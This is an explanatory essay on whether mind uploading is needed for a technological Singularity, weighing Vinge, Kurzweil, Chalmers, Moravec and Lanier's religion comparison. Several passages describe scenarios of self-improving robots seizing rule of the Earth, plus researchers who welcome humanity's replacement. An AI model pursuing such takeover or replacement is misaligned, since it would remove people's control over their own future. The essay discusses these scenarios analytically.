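# Is mind uploading a necessary part of the technological Singularity?

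## What the Singularity and mind uploading are

The technological Singularity is a period of technological change so fast or so deep that human affairs could not go on as before. Mind uploading means reproducing a particular person's mind in a computer. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of the Singularity idea, wrote that the Singularity "would involve people dying in the flesh and being uploaded into a computer", or else being annihilated, in *What Do You Do When the Techies Are Crazier Than the Luddites?*, an excerpt from his book *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010). Others define the Singularity without mentioning uploading, which is also absent from the earliest uses of the word.

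### The word "singularity"

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero, where it has no value. Physicists use it for the center of a black hole, where their equations break down. The word's first known application to human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which life as people knew it could not go on.

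Ulam wrote one sentence on the subject. He did not date the conversation, quote it directly, or make clear whether he or von Neumann had chosen the word "singularity." Just before that sentence, he quoted von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, so the context is the future of human culture in general. The remark does not mention superhuman minds or uploading. Lanier reads a good deal into it when he calls the Singularity an apocalyptic idea that von Neumann originally proposed.

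Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the term its modern sense. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he traced his first use of "technological singularity" to a scientific panel in 1982. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." In the column, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point no one could see past, which he likened to the inside of a black hole. He was partly describing a problem for novelists, since anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

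Ten years later, Vinge (1993) returned to Ulam's sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He noted that von Neumann had used the same word, but thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, "not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge himself considered superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", without which the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb.

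The word was already being used more loosely. A 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, describes the Singularity as a time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the word to a much larger audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the Singularity as a period in which rapid change transforms human life irreversibly, and two pages later as the culmination of a merger between people and their technology. By merger he means joining living brains to computers until most of a person's thinking is nonbiological. Kurzweil also cited von Neumann, but he left out the words about changes in how people live. He took the remark as support for his own thesis that progress is exponential, whereas Vinge had treated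 the same sentence as close to his own idea but not the same.

The philosopher David Chalmers later sorted out these meanings. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a core sense, which is an intelligence explosion: intelligent systems design better ones, which design better ones still. There is also a very strict sense, closer to the mathematics, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose that AI systems design computer chips, and that they double computing speed with every two years of work as they themselves experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The total is

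2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

and within those four years speed passes every finite limit. The laws of physics almost certainly forbid the last part, as Chalmers grants, though he thinks machines might still go far beyond human capacity in a fairly short time. Uploading is not part of any of the three senses.

### How uploading would work

Nobody has uploaded a human mind. The proposals take two main forms, copying a brain and replacing it part by part.

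Copying a mind depends on brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to behave as the original brain would. In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, the researcher Anders Sandberg (2013) describes the basic idea as scanning the structure of a particular brain, building a faithful software model of it, and running the model on suitable hardware. He adds that this could produce intelligence in software even if no one understands how intelligence works.

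In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes one version of uploading. Technicians freeze the brain and analyze it layer by layer, recording where the neurons and other relevant parts lie and how they connect. They then load the record into a computer model that also contains an accurate simulation of how neurons behave over time. The simulation is necessary because frozen tissue can preserve the wiring, but its neurons don't fire. In a perfect copy, every neuron would have a counterpart in the computer that gave the same output for the same input. Finally, the technicians would connect the model to artificial eyes, ears and limbs, or to a virtual environment, and start it, producing a running mind called an upload. They could do so at once or much later, perhaps long after the person's death.

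The best-known account of part-by-part replacement is in *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) first rules out alternatives. Genetic engineering would still leave people with protein brains, whose neurons switch less than a thousand times a second. Transplanting a human brain into a robot body would keep the brain's fixed intelligence, which he considers the biggest handicap. He then describes a way to get the mind out of the brain, in a story where the reader is the patient.

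The patient is awake, with the skull anesthetized but not the brain. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain's surface. The instruments scan the first few millimeters, mapping the tissue's chemistry and detecting the pulses between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a general knowledge of how human brains work to write a program that models this top layer. A computer runs the program on the same inputs the living layer receives, and the surgeon adjusts the program until its outputs nearly match the layer's.

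The patient then gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the real tissue and send the simulation's signals to the rest of the brain instead. The patient can press and release the button as often as necessary and, Moravec writes, "should experience no difference". Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the idle tissue, and moves a fraction of a millimeter deeper. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty. When the surgeon lifts out the hand, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient wakes in a new artificial body.

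Moravec's surgeon removes whole layers at a time. Chalmers describes a finer-grained version in which tiny robots enter the brain and each attaches to a single neuron. Each robot learns to simulate its neuron, takes its place, and moves on to another until no original neurons are left.

The physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990, was not convinced by the button. He pointed out that a patient might easily fail to notice the loss of a small part of the brain. As the surgeon took more, less of a conscious self would remain to notice anything, and awareness could fade away whatever the computer did. Chalmers finds fading of this kind implausible, because it would require a person whose vision had dwindled to black and white, for example, to go on sincerely believing that nothing had changed. Pressing the button cannot settle the disagreement,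 since the patient would report no difference on either account.

Another objection is that the upload, even if conscious, would not be the same person as the patient. Mark Gubrud, a physicist writing for the blog *Futurisms* in 2010, argued that all such procedures make a copy and destroy the original, and that talk of "transferring" a mind relies on the idea of a soul under another name. He also recalled that enthusiasts in the 1980s and 1990s called the process "downloading" and thought of it mainly as a way to keep a backup. Chalmers leans toward thinking that a person could survive as an upload, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo a procedure that destroyed his brain.

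Lanier's phrase about "dying in the flesh" describes only some forms of uploading. Freezing and sectioning a brain destroys it at the start, while Moravec's operation destroys it gradually, as does any replacement that is completed. According to Chalmers, the tiny robots could in principle learn how each neuron behaves and leave it in place. A scanner outside the head might also work if it resembled today's functional magnetic resonance imaging but recorded activity down to individual neurons and synapses, the junctions between them. Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon and reported a common view that destructive uploading might be feasible first. A nondestructive method would leave the original person alive alongside the upload.

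### Five claims about the connection

Popular accounts often treat belief in the Singularity and belief in uploading as the same belief. For example, IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* introduces the "creed of the singularitarians" through the hope that people will soon upload their consciousness and never need to face death. But a person could hold that hope without expecting a Singularity, or expect a Singularity and think uploading impossible.

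The word "necessary" causes most of the confusion in this question, because something can be necessary by definition or necessary as a cause. A white Christmas, for example, requires snow on the ground by definition, because that is what the phrase means. It also requires freezing air as a cause, because the snow will not form without it, but that fact comes from knowledge of weather rather than from the meaning of the phrase.

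With that distinction in hand, there are at least five things that someone who links uploading to the Singularity might mean.

1. Uploading is part of what "Singularity" means. On this view, if machines far cleverer than any human ran the world and everybody still had a biological brain, that would not count as a Singularity. Lanier's sentence comes close to this but is slightly weaker, because it allows for annihilation instead.

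2. Uploading is a cause that the Singularity cannot do without, whatever the word means. Someone could accept Vinge's definition and still believe that engineers will never design a superhuman mind from scratch, and so will have to begin by copying a human one. A single workable route that avoided copying people would refute the claim.

3. Uploading is a sufficient route: it could bring about a Singularity by itself, though other developments could too. Chalmers gives brain emulation a similar role, as one reason among others to expect human-level AI. He thinks superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, would probably follow.

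4. Uploading is a likely result of the Singularity. Lanier mentions versions of the story in which the machines take over first, and the resulting global brain is so large that it can easily house everyone's consciousness. Uploading of this kind arrives too late to have been the cause.

5. Uploading is what people would need in order to keep up. Chalmers writes that to match nonbiological systems "we will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely." Moravec dreads a long life spent "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while they explain their discoveries in baby talk. Nothing in this claim would stop a Singularity from going ahead and leaving people behind.

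The claims differ in how much uploading they require. One emulated brain might be enough to start a Singularity, if its owners could copy it and run it fast. For humanity to keep up, everyone who wanted to take part would need to be uploaded. Moravec, one of the most enthusiastic advocates of uploading, wanted it so that people could join in, but he did not think machines needed it to become superintelligent. He expected robotics and conventional AI research to achieve that, with "superb intellectual capabilities" on sale by about 2030, and the surgeon in his story is already a robot.

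## Lanier's argument and the comparison with religion

Lanier's sentence about people dying in the flesh comes at the end of a ten-paragraph passage in *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, a book extract published by Zócalo Public Square. The passage is mainly about religious belief and how a similar belief might affect engineers. Lanier mentions uploading twice in the passage, neither time as the cause of the Singularity.

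### Minsky's story

Lanier starts with a story that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used to tell over dinner in the early 1980s. Minsky was his mentor and his boss at an MIT research lab. In Beauty at Work's *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a two-part podcast from December 2025 and January 2026, Lanier says Minsky really believed that computers would come alive and become a new species.

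The story takes place twenty or thirty years into the twenty-first century. Computers and robots learn to build copies of themselves, and intelligent software makes each copy a little better than its maker. Each generation therefore takes less time to build the next. People may think they are still in charge until the improvement becomes so fast that superintelligent robots suddenly rule the Earth.

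This story describes an intelligence explosion, so it is a Singularity in Chalmers's core sense of the word, but nobody in it scans a brain. The people lose control of the planet, but Lanier does not say that they lose their bodies or their lives. Minsky could tell the whole story without uploading, even though the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, lists him among the writers who support Moravec's and Kurzweil's expectation that human minds will move into machines.

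Lanier then mentions some variants. In one, microscopic robots form a "gray goo" that eats the Earth. In another, the internet comes alive and raises an army of connected machines. Lanier brings up uploading only after these, as something people "might then enjoy" once the machines have taken over.

### Timing, and the choice between uploading and annihilation

Lanier grew up in rural New Mexico, where gas stations and hardware stores often displayed paintings of the Rapture. The paintings usually showed cars crashing into each other after their virtuous drivers had risen to heaven. He says books about the Singularity are as common in computer science departments as Rapture pictures are in evangelical bookstores.

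Lanier objects to the Singularity's expected date, not to the whole idea. On a cosmic scale, he writes, higher forms of consciousness might keep arising until the universe becomes a brain. He hopes that over thousands or millions of years humanity will turn into something more wonderful than anyone can now describe, since the alternatives are extinction or "stodgy stasis." In his view, the difference between sanity and fanaticism depends on whether believers can avoid confusing the distant future with the near one. Someone who expects the Rapture any day might see little point in fixing the problems of this life, and might even welcome a war that could bring it on. Similarly, people who expect the Singularity soon might stop designing technology to serve people and prepare for the Singularity instead.

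This charge of fanaticism depends on the forecast being wrong, but the passage contains no argument that machines will fail to improve themselves within a few decades. Lanier supplied one later, in *The Myth Of AI*, a 2014 conversation for the website Edge. He said that believers point to accelerating technical progress, but that travelers who know they are accelerating still can't work out when they will arrive unless they know how far away the destination is. That is a good objection to anyone who names a year with confidence, but if the distance is unknown, nobody can be confident that it is long. Minsky set his story in roughly 2020 to 2030, a period that is already more than half over.

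Uploading can make the confusion of timescales worse, because people who expect to live forever have a personal stake in every future century. The writer Bryant McGill quotes a 2026 podcast in which the technologist Alexander Wissner-Gross discussed engineering projects to keep the Earth habitable a billion years from now. Wissner-Gross said "it's our problem too" for listeners who recognize that "uploading is imminent."

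Lanier writes that people can detect whether technology is improving human life, and he cites *Star Trek* as a picture of what that might look like. The Singularity, by contrast, would in his account mean either uploading or annihilation "in an imperceptible instant." He concludes that the living could never verify it, any more than they could verify the Rapture. This conclusion depends on there being only two possible outcomes. If people could also go on living under the rule of robots, some of them might notice. Minsky's story, Lanier's first example of the Singularity, has this third outcome, but Lanier's description leaves it out.

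### Computers without people

Lanier's wider argument, which doesn't depend on that sentence, is that a computer "isn't even there unless a person experiences it." Without a person, there is still a warm piece of silicon with electricity running through it, but the bits mean nothing unless someone's culture has taught them how to interpret the patterns. A real bullet kills people whatever they believe about it, while a virtual bullet exists only if somebody recognizes it as a picture of a bullet.

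He thinks Silicon Valley has lost sight of this. As he describes them, many technologists regard all of reality as one big information system with higher and lower levels. In their view, a web page ranks above a single letter, a brain above a web page, and the internet may soon rank above a brain. People have no special place in this ranking. Once the network is large enough, they will be obsolete, and it will either leave them behind or absorb them.

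Lanier's example of the harm is a Microsoft Word feature that some friends of his designed to guess what a writer wanted to do. The program would often misidentify text as the start of an indented outline, and people then had to do extra work to manage its guesses. Lanier believes the feature's real function was to promote the idea that the computer is evolving into a life-form that understands people better than they understand themselves.

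In an older essay, *Mindless Thought Experiments*, Lanier argued that believing a program is intelligent could make software worse. Users who believe this tend to adapt to the program. If they think it is only a tool, they complain, and the designers learn what to fix. He read the Turing test similarly. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. If the judge cannot, the computer may have become more like a human, but the human may also have become more like a computer. Lanier thought this was already happening with credit ratings, because people had changed their habits to suit simple databases, which made the databases seem intelligent.

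These claims about how people behave are plausible, though he supports them with examples rather than measurements. They also don't refute Minsky's story. If a computer's contents mean nothing without a human interpreter, that undermines the idea that an upload would have a mind of its own, but a robot that digs up ore and assembles more robots will do so whether or not anyone interprets its bits.

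Lanier came close to this point himself in the Edge conversation. He asked his audience to imagine cheap 3D-printed drones that fly around killing people, and argued that it makes no difference whether terrorists or an AI program sent them. In his view, the danger is in the "actuator," the part that acts on the physical world, and talk of AI distracts from the political problem of controlling such devices. But if the drones are equally deadly either way, a machine does not need a mind, let alone a copy of a human one, to do enormous damage.

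### Neurons and raindrops

*Mindless Thought Experiments* also contains Lanier's most direct attack on uploading. He first grants the usual story of part-by-part replacement, in which a patient swaps neurons one at a time for silicon chips and remains conscious throughout. He then changes the story so that a radio transceiver replaces each neuron and communicates with a nearby computer that simulates the missing cell. When enough neurons have been replaced, the simulated ones can communicate directly inside the computer and the patient can throw away the radios, so the whole mind is now a program, or a list of numbers.

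But a rainstorm can also provide a list of numbers if a sensor records the position of every drop. Lanier says that someone who searched through all possible computers up to some enormous size would find one that treated those numbers as a program exactly equivalent to the patient's brain. He asks whether the storm would then be conscious, and whether it would be the patient.

An obvious objection is that the rain is only a passive program, with nothing to run it. Lanier responds by measuring a larger storm and finding a computer that treats its drops as both the program and the machine that runs it. Critics might then say that this machine is never switched on, so he records how the drops move over several minutes and matches their motion to the brain's changing activity. If they object that raindrops do not influence each other, he replaces them with asteroids, which pull on each other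 by gravity. By the end of the argument, the patient's mind is everywhere, including in birth rate statistics and the dimples of gummy bears.

Anyone who finds this absurd has to say which step was mistaken, and Lanier reports that AI enthusiasts disagree about which. Some say that a conscious object must be the smallest physical system that could carry out the computation, a test the brain would almost certainly fail. A few accept that minds are everywhere, which commits them to strange extra ones, such as a mind made of a person's brain and the plate of pasta they are eating.

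A better reply starts from the perfect copy that Chalmers describes, in which every simulated neuron must give the same output as the original for the same input, including inputs that never arrive. The upload would therefore have given a different answer if someone had asked it a different question, while the raindrops would have fallen the same way whatever anyone asked. They match the brain's history only because Lanier searched for a computer that would make them match. The asteroids do affect each other, but there is no reason to think that nudging one would change the swarm the way a new sight or sound would change the brain.

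This rules out the rain, but it doesn't prove that a system passing the test would be conscious. Lanier's stated conclusion still holds, because he claims only that there is a real problem, not that he knows where consciousness is.

But suppose Lanier is right that no program can ever be conscious. Moravec's surgeon would then be killing patients and leaving talking machines in their place, and uploading would not let anyone escape death. Minsky's robots could still go on building better robots. Lanier's strongest philosophical argument is therefore against uploading, and it counts against the Singularity only if the Singularity requires uploading.

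In the same essay, Lanier says belief in AI can turn into a religion, and he says he means the word literally. He writes that enthusiasts, including Moravec, often hope to avoid death by transferring their brains into machines. This plan works only if machines can be conscious, so people who want to live forever have a strong motive to believe that machines can be. That motive is a reason to check their arguments carefully, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

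### An angel that saves or kills

In the Edge conversation four years after his book, Lanier compared AI to religion at length without relying on uploading. He said that the threshold people call the Singularity or superintelligence resembles a superstitious idea of divinity, in which an entity runs the world and people might pray to it or influence it, and are supposed to regard it with terrified awe.

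Lanier also asked who benefits. In the history of religion, he said, people often believed they were working for a god when in practice they were supporting a class of priests. His modern example was automatic translation, which depended on examples from millions of human translators. Companies had to collect new examples every day because slang and current events keep changing, and they did not pay the translators for them. He argued that as long as the public thought of the program as an independent intelligent being, people would not notice the translators whose work it contained.

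Lanier has kept to this theme. Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) reports an April lecture in which he proposed thinking of AI as a very large collaboration among the people whose writing went into it. The usual alternative, he said, is a "super alien angel who's going to come and save us or kill us." Like his sentence from 2010, this offers two possible fates, but salvation, which could take any form, has replaced uploading. He added that he was criticizing the culture around AI, and that he is "kind of down with" the tool itself.

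Lanier has also given a less lofty explanation for the appeal of the angel. In *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, Boran (2026) reports that Lanier told the podcast *StarTalk* that a young man who earns a lot and thinks he is the center of the universe will of course think he is making God. Lanier admitted that he was much the same at 20, when he was working on virtual reality.

Lanier has also made the argument about design in a more general form. In The Gray Area's *Will AI become God?* (2025), a Vox interview, he said that a mathematician can advance mathematics by proving a theorem that nobody else ever reads, but that technology has to be for someone. He worries about what happens when its makers start treating the technology itself as that someone. In the second part of the Beauty at Work conversation, he said that technology "for its own sake" always turns out to be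 for the sake of whoever owns the big computer.

All of this is compatible with machines becoming far more capable than people. Lanier disagrees in a 2023 Guardian interview, excerpted by REDEF, calling the idea of AI surpassing human ability "silly because it's made of human abilities." He says that a car can go faster than a runner, but nobody concludes that it has become a better runner. Yet the car does go faster, even though it is also made of human knowledge, and cars changed cities and work regardless of what anybody called them. An AI system could likewise be made entirely of human contributions and still bring about a Singularity in Vinge's sense.

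Some people in the field do hold views like the ones Lanier criticizes. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay on AI researchers who would not mind if machines replaced humanity. Lanier said he often heard such talk at dinners and parties. On this view, people who favor humans over AI have caught a kind of mind virus, and the right thing to do is to "get out of the way." He thought that few people believed this, but that those who did held influential positions. The essay also quotes Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Sutton said he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA," and that it would be OK for humanity to disappear if it was really holding the universe back.

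Nobody who holds this view expects to be uploaded. Sutton himself compares the machines to children who inherit the Earth. This outcome resembles annihilation, the other half of Lanier's pair, except that the view's adherents approve of it.

### What uploading adds to the likeness

Geraci makes the scholarly case for the comparison with religion. He uses the name "Apocalyptic AI" for popular science books that promise immortality through uploading and the resurrection of the dead through exact copies of their personalities. His main examples are two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. He compares these books with ancient Jewish and Christian texts, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, and finds the same structure in both groups.

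In the ancient texts, good people suffer under the forces of evil. God has an unchangeable plan to soon defeat those forces and set up a new kingdom, where the saved will live forever in glorified bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil's accounts, people suffer because their bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die. The evolution of technology will just as inevitably rescue them soon. They will live forever as software in a virtual world, and may bring back the dead by simulating them.

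The table sets out Geraci's parallels, together with what would remain of each if the Singularity came and nobody could be uploaded.

| Ancient apocalyptic belief | Moravec and Kurzweil | A Singularity without uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Evil makes good people suffer | The body limits and finally kills the mind | Not needed |
| God will soon transform the world | Machines will soon become transcendently intelligent | Remains, if the date is near |
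| The outcome is certain | Technological progress is inevitable | Optional |
| A perfect new kingdom | A virtual world, and eventually a thinking universe | A transformed world, which may be a bad one |
| The saved receive glorified bodies | People become software | Gone |
| The dead rise | Computers simulate the dead | Gone |

Without mind uploading, the Singularity story loses everything that happens to the believer personally. A great change and a being of immense power are still coming, but no one is promised a share in its glory. Minsky's story is like this, with an end to the present age but no heaven.

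Salvation could also come without uploading. Geraci notes that the engineer Kevin Warwick, whom he includes among the Apocalyptic AI authors, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Another, David Levy, doesn't say exactly whether or how people will upload their minds. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) reviews a book by Adam Becker that opens with the hopes of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. These include "[p]erfect health, immortality" and a standard of living for everyone at least as good as a mansion with robotic servants. A superintelligence that cured every disease could provide much of that to people who still had their original brains. The resemblance to religion is therefore strongest with uploading, but still recognizable without it.

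Geraci's comparison has limits. He made uploading part of the definition of Apocalyptic AI, so the authors who fit the definition naturally care about uploading. His principal texts do not include Vinge's 1993 paper, for example. Geraci also claims that Judaeo-Christian belief produced these ideas, but a similar structure alone cannot prove that, since most people would like to avoid death whatever their religion.

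Geraci's better evidence is a contrast with Japan. Shinto finds sacred power in both natural and manmade objects, and Japanese factories often held ceremonies with Shinto priests when they introduced their first industrial robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. In Japan, religion influenced how people received robots without leading them to expect an apocalypse. This supports the idea that culture affects which stories people tell about machines, but it has no bearing on whether machines will overtake people. Geraci says his argument holds whether or not the predictions are accurate.

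### The "geek religion" complaint

The comparison has long irritated believers in an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three serious theses called "Singularity," about accelerating change, unpredictability and self-improving intelligence. He then described a "dreaded fourth meaning," which he called apocalyptism. He wrote that it arises when someone reads a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity and learns none of the three theses, only that some crazy nerds expect an unspecified "huge nerd thing" to happen and that it is "geek religion."

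Four years later, in *Jaron Lanier*, the blogger Socrates (2011) introduced an interview with Lanier by saying he had seen videos in which Lanier called the Singularity a new religion for geeks. Yudkowsky's description is not quite fair to Lanier, who had heard the idea from Minsky in person and gives a clear account of how the robots are supposed to improve. But he then moves straight on to the variants and the Rapture paintings without saying which step would fail. A reader who thinks self-improving machines are likely will learn from the passage what sort of person holds that belief, but not why it is false.

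However, some of the religious language comes from the Singularity's proponents. Geraci points out that Kurzweil describes his work as a "spiritual quest" and writes of the need for a new religion. In online discussions, some people who take the Singularity seriously have also admitted that certain fellow believers act very religiously. One of their examples was a Facebook group called Singularity 2045, which asked its members to message friends or strangers about the Singularity on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier, saying that greater awareness would make it come sooner.

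A monthly ritual, a fixed date and a duty to spread the word are familiar from religious life. None of them requires uploading. In its sample message, the group promised a nanobot revolution, self-aware AI and a technological utopia, but did not mention uploading. The same participants in these discussions also thought the Singularity differed from the Rapture because it has a plausible mechanism. People can examine the claim that better designers will build still better designers, and look for where it might fail.

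### Do believers neglect the present?

Lanier's most practical charge is that people who expect the Singularity soon will stop caring about present problems. The science journalist John Horgan makes a similar accusation in *The Singularity Cult*. He writes that AI is damaging the environment, increasing inequality, undermining democracy and making a world war more likely. According to Horgan, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responds by calling for more AI, on the theory that "supersmart machines will save us." If Horgan describes Altman's view correctly, it fits Lanier's prediction well, because Altman expects the Singularity to solve these problems and so wants to hasten it.

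The computer scientist Cal Newport gives a more specific example in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He blames OpenAI for hacking attacks in the summer of 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says OpenAI gave AI agents dangerous features, removed their restrictions and let them loose without proper barriers because it was desperate for progress on a hacking test that it regarded as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. Newport calls this negligent, but a company can also be careless because it wants to beat its competitors, and one incident is not enough to tell whether the cause was competition or a belief about the future.

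Belief in a coming upheaval can also move people to act. A person who thinks that superintelligence is near and might be dangerous has an urgent reason to work on making it safe. Wissner-Gross's belief in uploading led him to take on an additional problem, though not the most pressing one. Religious expectation doesn't always make people passive either, though Lanier would not be reassured by the political activity it can inspire. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* cites a Pew survey in which about four in ten American adults said that they were living in the end times, and argues that such convictions have significantly affected American policy in the Middle East.

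To show that the expectation itself causes neglect, researchers would need to compare people who expect a Singularity soon with otherwise similar people who do not. They could measure each group's saving, voting, charitable giving or work on existing problems, ideally before and after people change their minds. Horgan's and Newport's examples are a reason to do such a study, but they do not establish causation.

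Lanier now seems just as worried about despair. In the first part of the Beauty at Work conversation, he said that many undergraduates he talks to feel that life is pointless and that theirs is the last generation. They expect to have no jobs or purpose, and to die when AI takes over. He blames the technology industry for telling them that people will be obsolete. This is one man's report of his conversations, but the students he describes expect to die without the consolation of being uploaded.

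## The view that merging with machines is what the Singularity means

Contrary to what Lanier's students fear, Kurzweil expects people to become far more intelligent along with their machines, and he includes this in his definition of the Singularity. Something therefore has to happen to human brains before there can be a Singularity in his sense. This is the best argument that uploading, or something like it, is necessary by definition.

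### The definitions of 2005

Kurzweil's 2005 book defines the Singularity both as an irreversible change in human life and as a merger between people and their technology. Anything that changed life enough would meet the first definition, but the second requires a particular process. Kurzweil assumes that this process will produce the change.

He also includes the merger in his history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs according to where information is stored and processed. Atoms hold the information in the first epoch, DNA in the second, brains in the third, and human technology in the fourth. In the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, the combined intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganizes ordinary matter into computers. People build a machine as intelligent as a person at the end of the fourth epoch, and the Singularity begins with the fifth.

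Kurzweil expected the merger to start with nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, which would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. Once machine intelligence was in the brain, its power would at least double every year, while the biological part stayed the same. If the nanobots began with a thousandth of the brain's capacity, they would match it after ten doublings and exceed it a thousandfold after twenty.

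Kurzweil confused matters in a dialogue he wrote the same year, *So what is the singularity?* (2005). An imaginary questioner asks whether the "intimate merger" between people and technology is the Singularity, and Kurzweil answers, "No, that's just the precursor." The Singularity comes later, when machines that redesign themselves have made progress so fast that "non-enhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it." This version defines the Singularity by the speed of progress rather than by the merger, and machines with no connection to anyone's brain could also make progress too fast for ordinary people to follow.

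### Virtual neurons in the cloud

Kurzweil is much clearer in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*. He writes that nanotechnology will eventually let people expand their brains "with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud," and so merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He then says, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." The book's subtitle is *When We Merge with AI*.

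Kurzweil wants to connect the upper levels of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, to virtual neurons. These are pieces of software that do the job of neurons on a distant computer. His first reason is speed, since neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and digital circuits at several billion. His second is that extra layers would allow more abstract ideas than people can now imagine. In an interview for Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that thinking would feel the same as it does now, except that thoughts would be deeper and answers would appear without anyone typing a question into a phone.

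The book's timetable has one part for machines and another for people.

| Date | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| By 2029 | AI passes a demanding Turing test and far exceeds the best humans in most fields | No change to the brain |
| 2030s | AI becomes superintelligent | Brains connect to the cloud, and the nonbiological part of the mind gains thousands of times the capacity of the biological part |
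| By 2045 | Computing continues to improve | Minds expand millions of times over, which is the Singularity |

On Kurzweil's account, nothing sudden happens to people in 2045. He says that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, a mind that reached a thousandfold expansion in early 2032 would reach a millionfold a little over thirteen years later, in 2045. But he does not explain why a million should be the threshold. RDCO (2026), a set of notes on a podcast interview he gave that January, lists his forecast for 2045 as only 1,000 times.

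AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the 2005 book's argument for the date as an extrapolation from computer hardware, rather than a forecast about brains, combined with a guess about how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society. In his dialogue from that year, Kurzweil estimates that one brain performs the equivalent of about 10^16 calculations per second, which comes to a little under 10^26 for everyone alive in 2005. He expects the machine intelligence created in 2045 alone to be a billion times more powerful than all those brains combined, or nearly 10^35 calculations per second.

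That hardware could arrive on time while brain implants remained decades away. The Singularity would then be late by the 2024 definition, even though every number used to predict the date was correct.

### Superintelligence without a merger

If AI systems did nearly all scientific research and ran most companies by 2040, but only a few paralyzed patients had computers connected to their brains, the Singularity would not yet have happened by Kurzweil's 2024 definition. He expects a somewhat similar period, because he predicts that machines will surpass people well before the merger is complete.

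Several technology executives now use the word "Singularity" without requiring that people merge with machines. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered the Singularity on January 1. One sign they cited was that incorporations through a Stripe service for new companies had more than doubled. Elon Musk had made the same announcement in January, and Sam Altman agreed in July. In October, Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the Singularity had begun this year.

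Musk and Altman have also said that people will eventually need to merge with computers, because they see it as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. They see merging as a way to cope with the Singularity after it has begun, while Kurzweil says that merging is the Singularity. Kahn calls Kurzweil's view a "twist" on Vinge's idea.

### How merger differs from uploading

In the merger that Kurzweil describes, nanobots connect the brain to something larger but, unlike Moravec's surgeon, leave its tissue in place. Nobody is copied, and the person goes on living in the same body. Lanier's phrase about "dying in the flesh" therefore does not fit what Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the Singularity, means by the word. His definition makes merger a necessary part of the Singularity, but not uploading.

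The difference between merging with machines and uploading becomes harder to see as the merger goes on. After a millionfold expansion of a person's thinking capacity, the original brain would supply only about a millionth of it. Kurzweil told *Wired* in 2024, in an interview quoted by NAB Amplify, that an advantage of the cloud is that "it's completely backed up." Someone who did nearly all their thinking on backed-up computers would already have much of what an upload has.

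In *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think* (Psychology Today, 2000), Kurzweil asked how a brain enhanced a trillionfold by implants would differ from a computer based on a brain scan and then extended a trillionfold. One answer is that implants add new capacity without necessarily reproducing what was there before. If a woman's childhood memories were still only in her original neurons when she died, the cloud could preserve most of her thinking power but not those memories. Saving them would require copying the old tissue too, which would be uploading. A merger could therefore lead to uploading or stop short of it.

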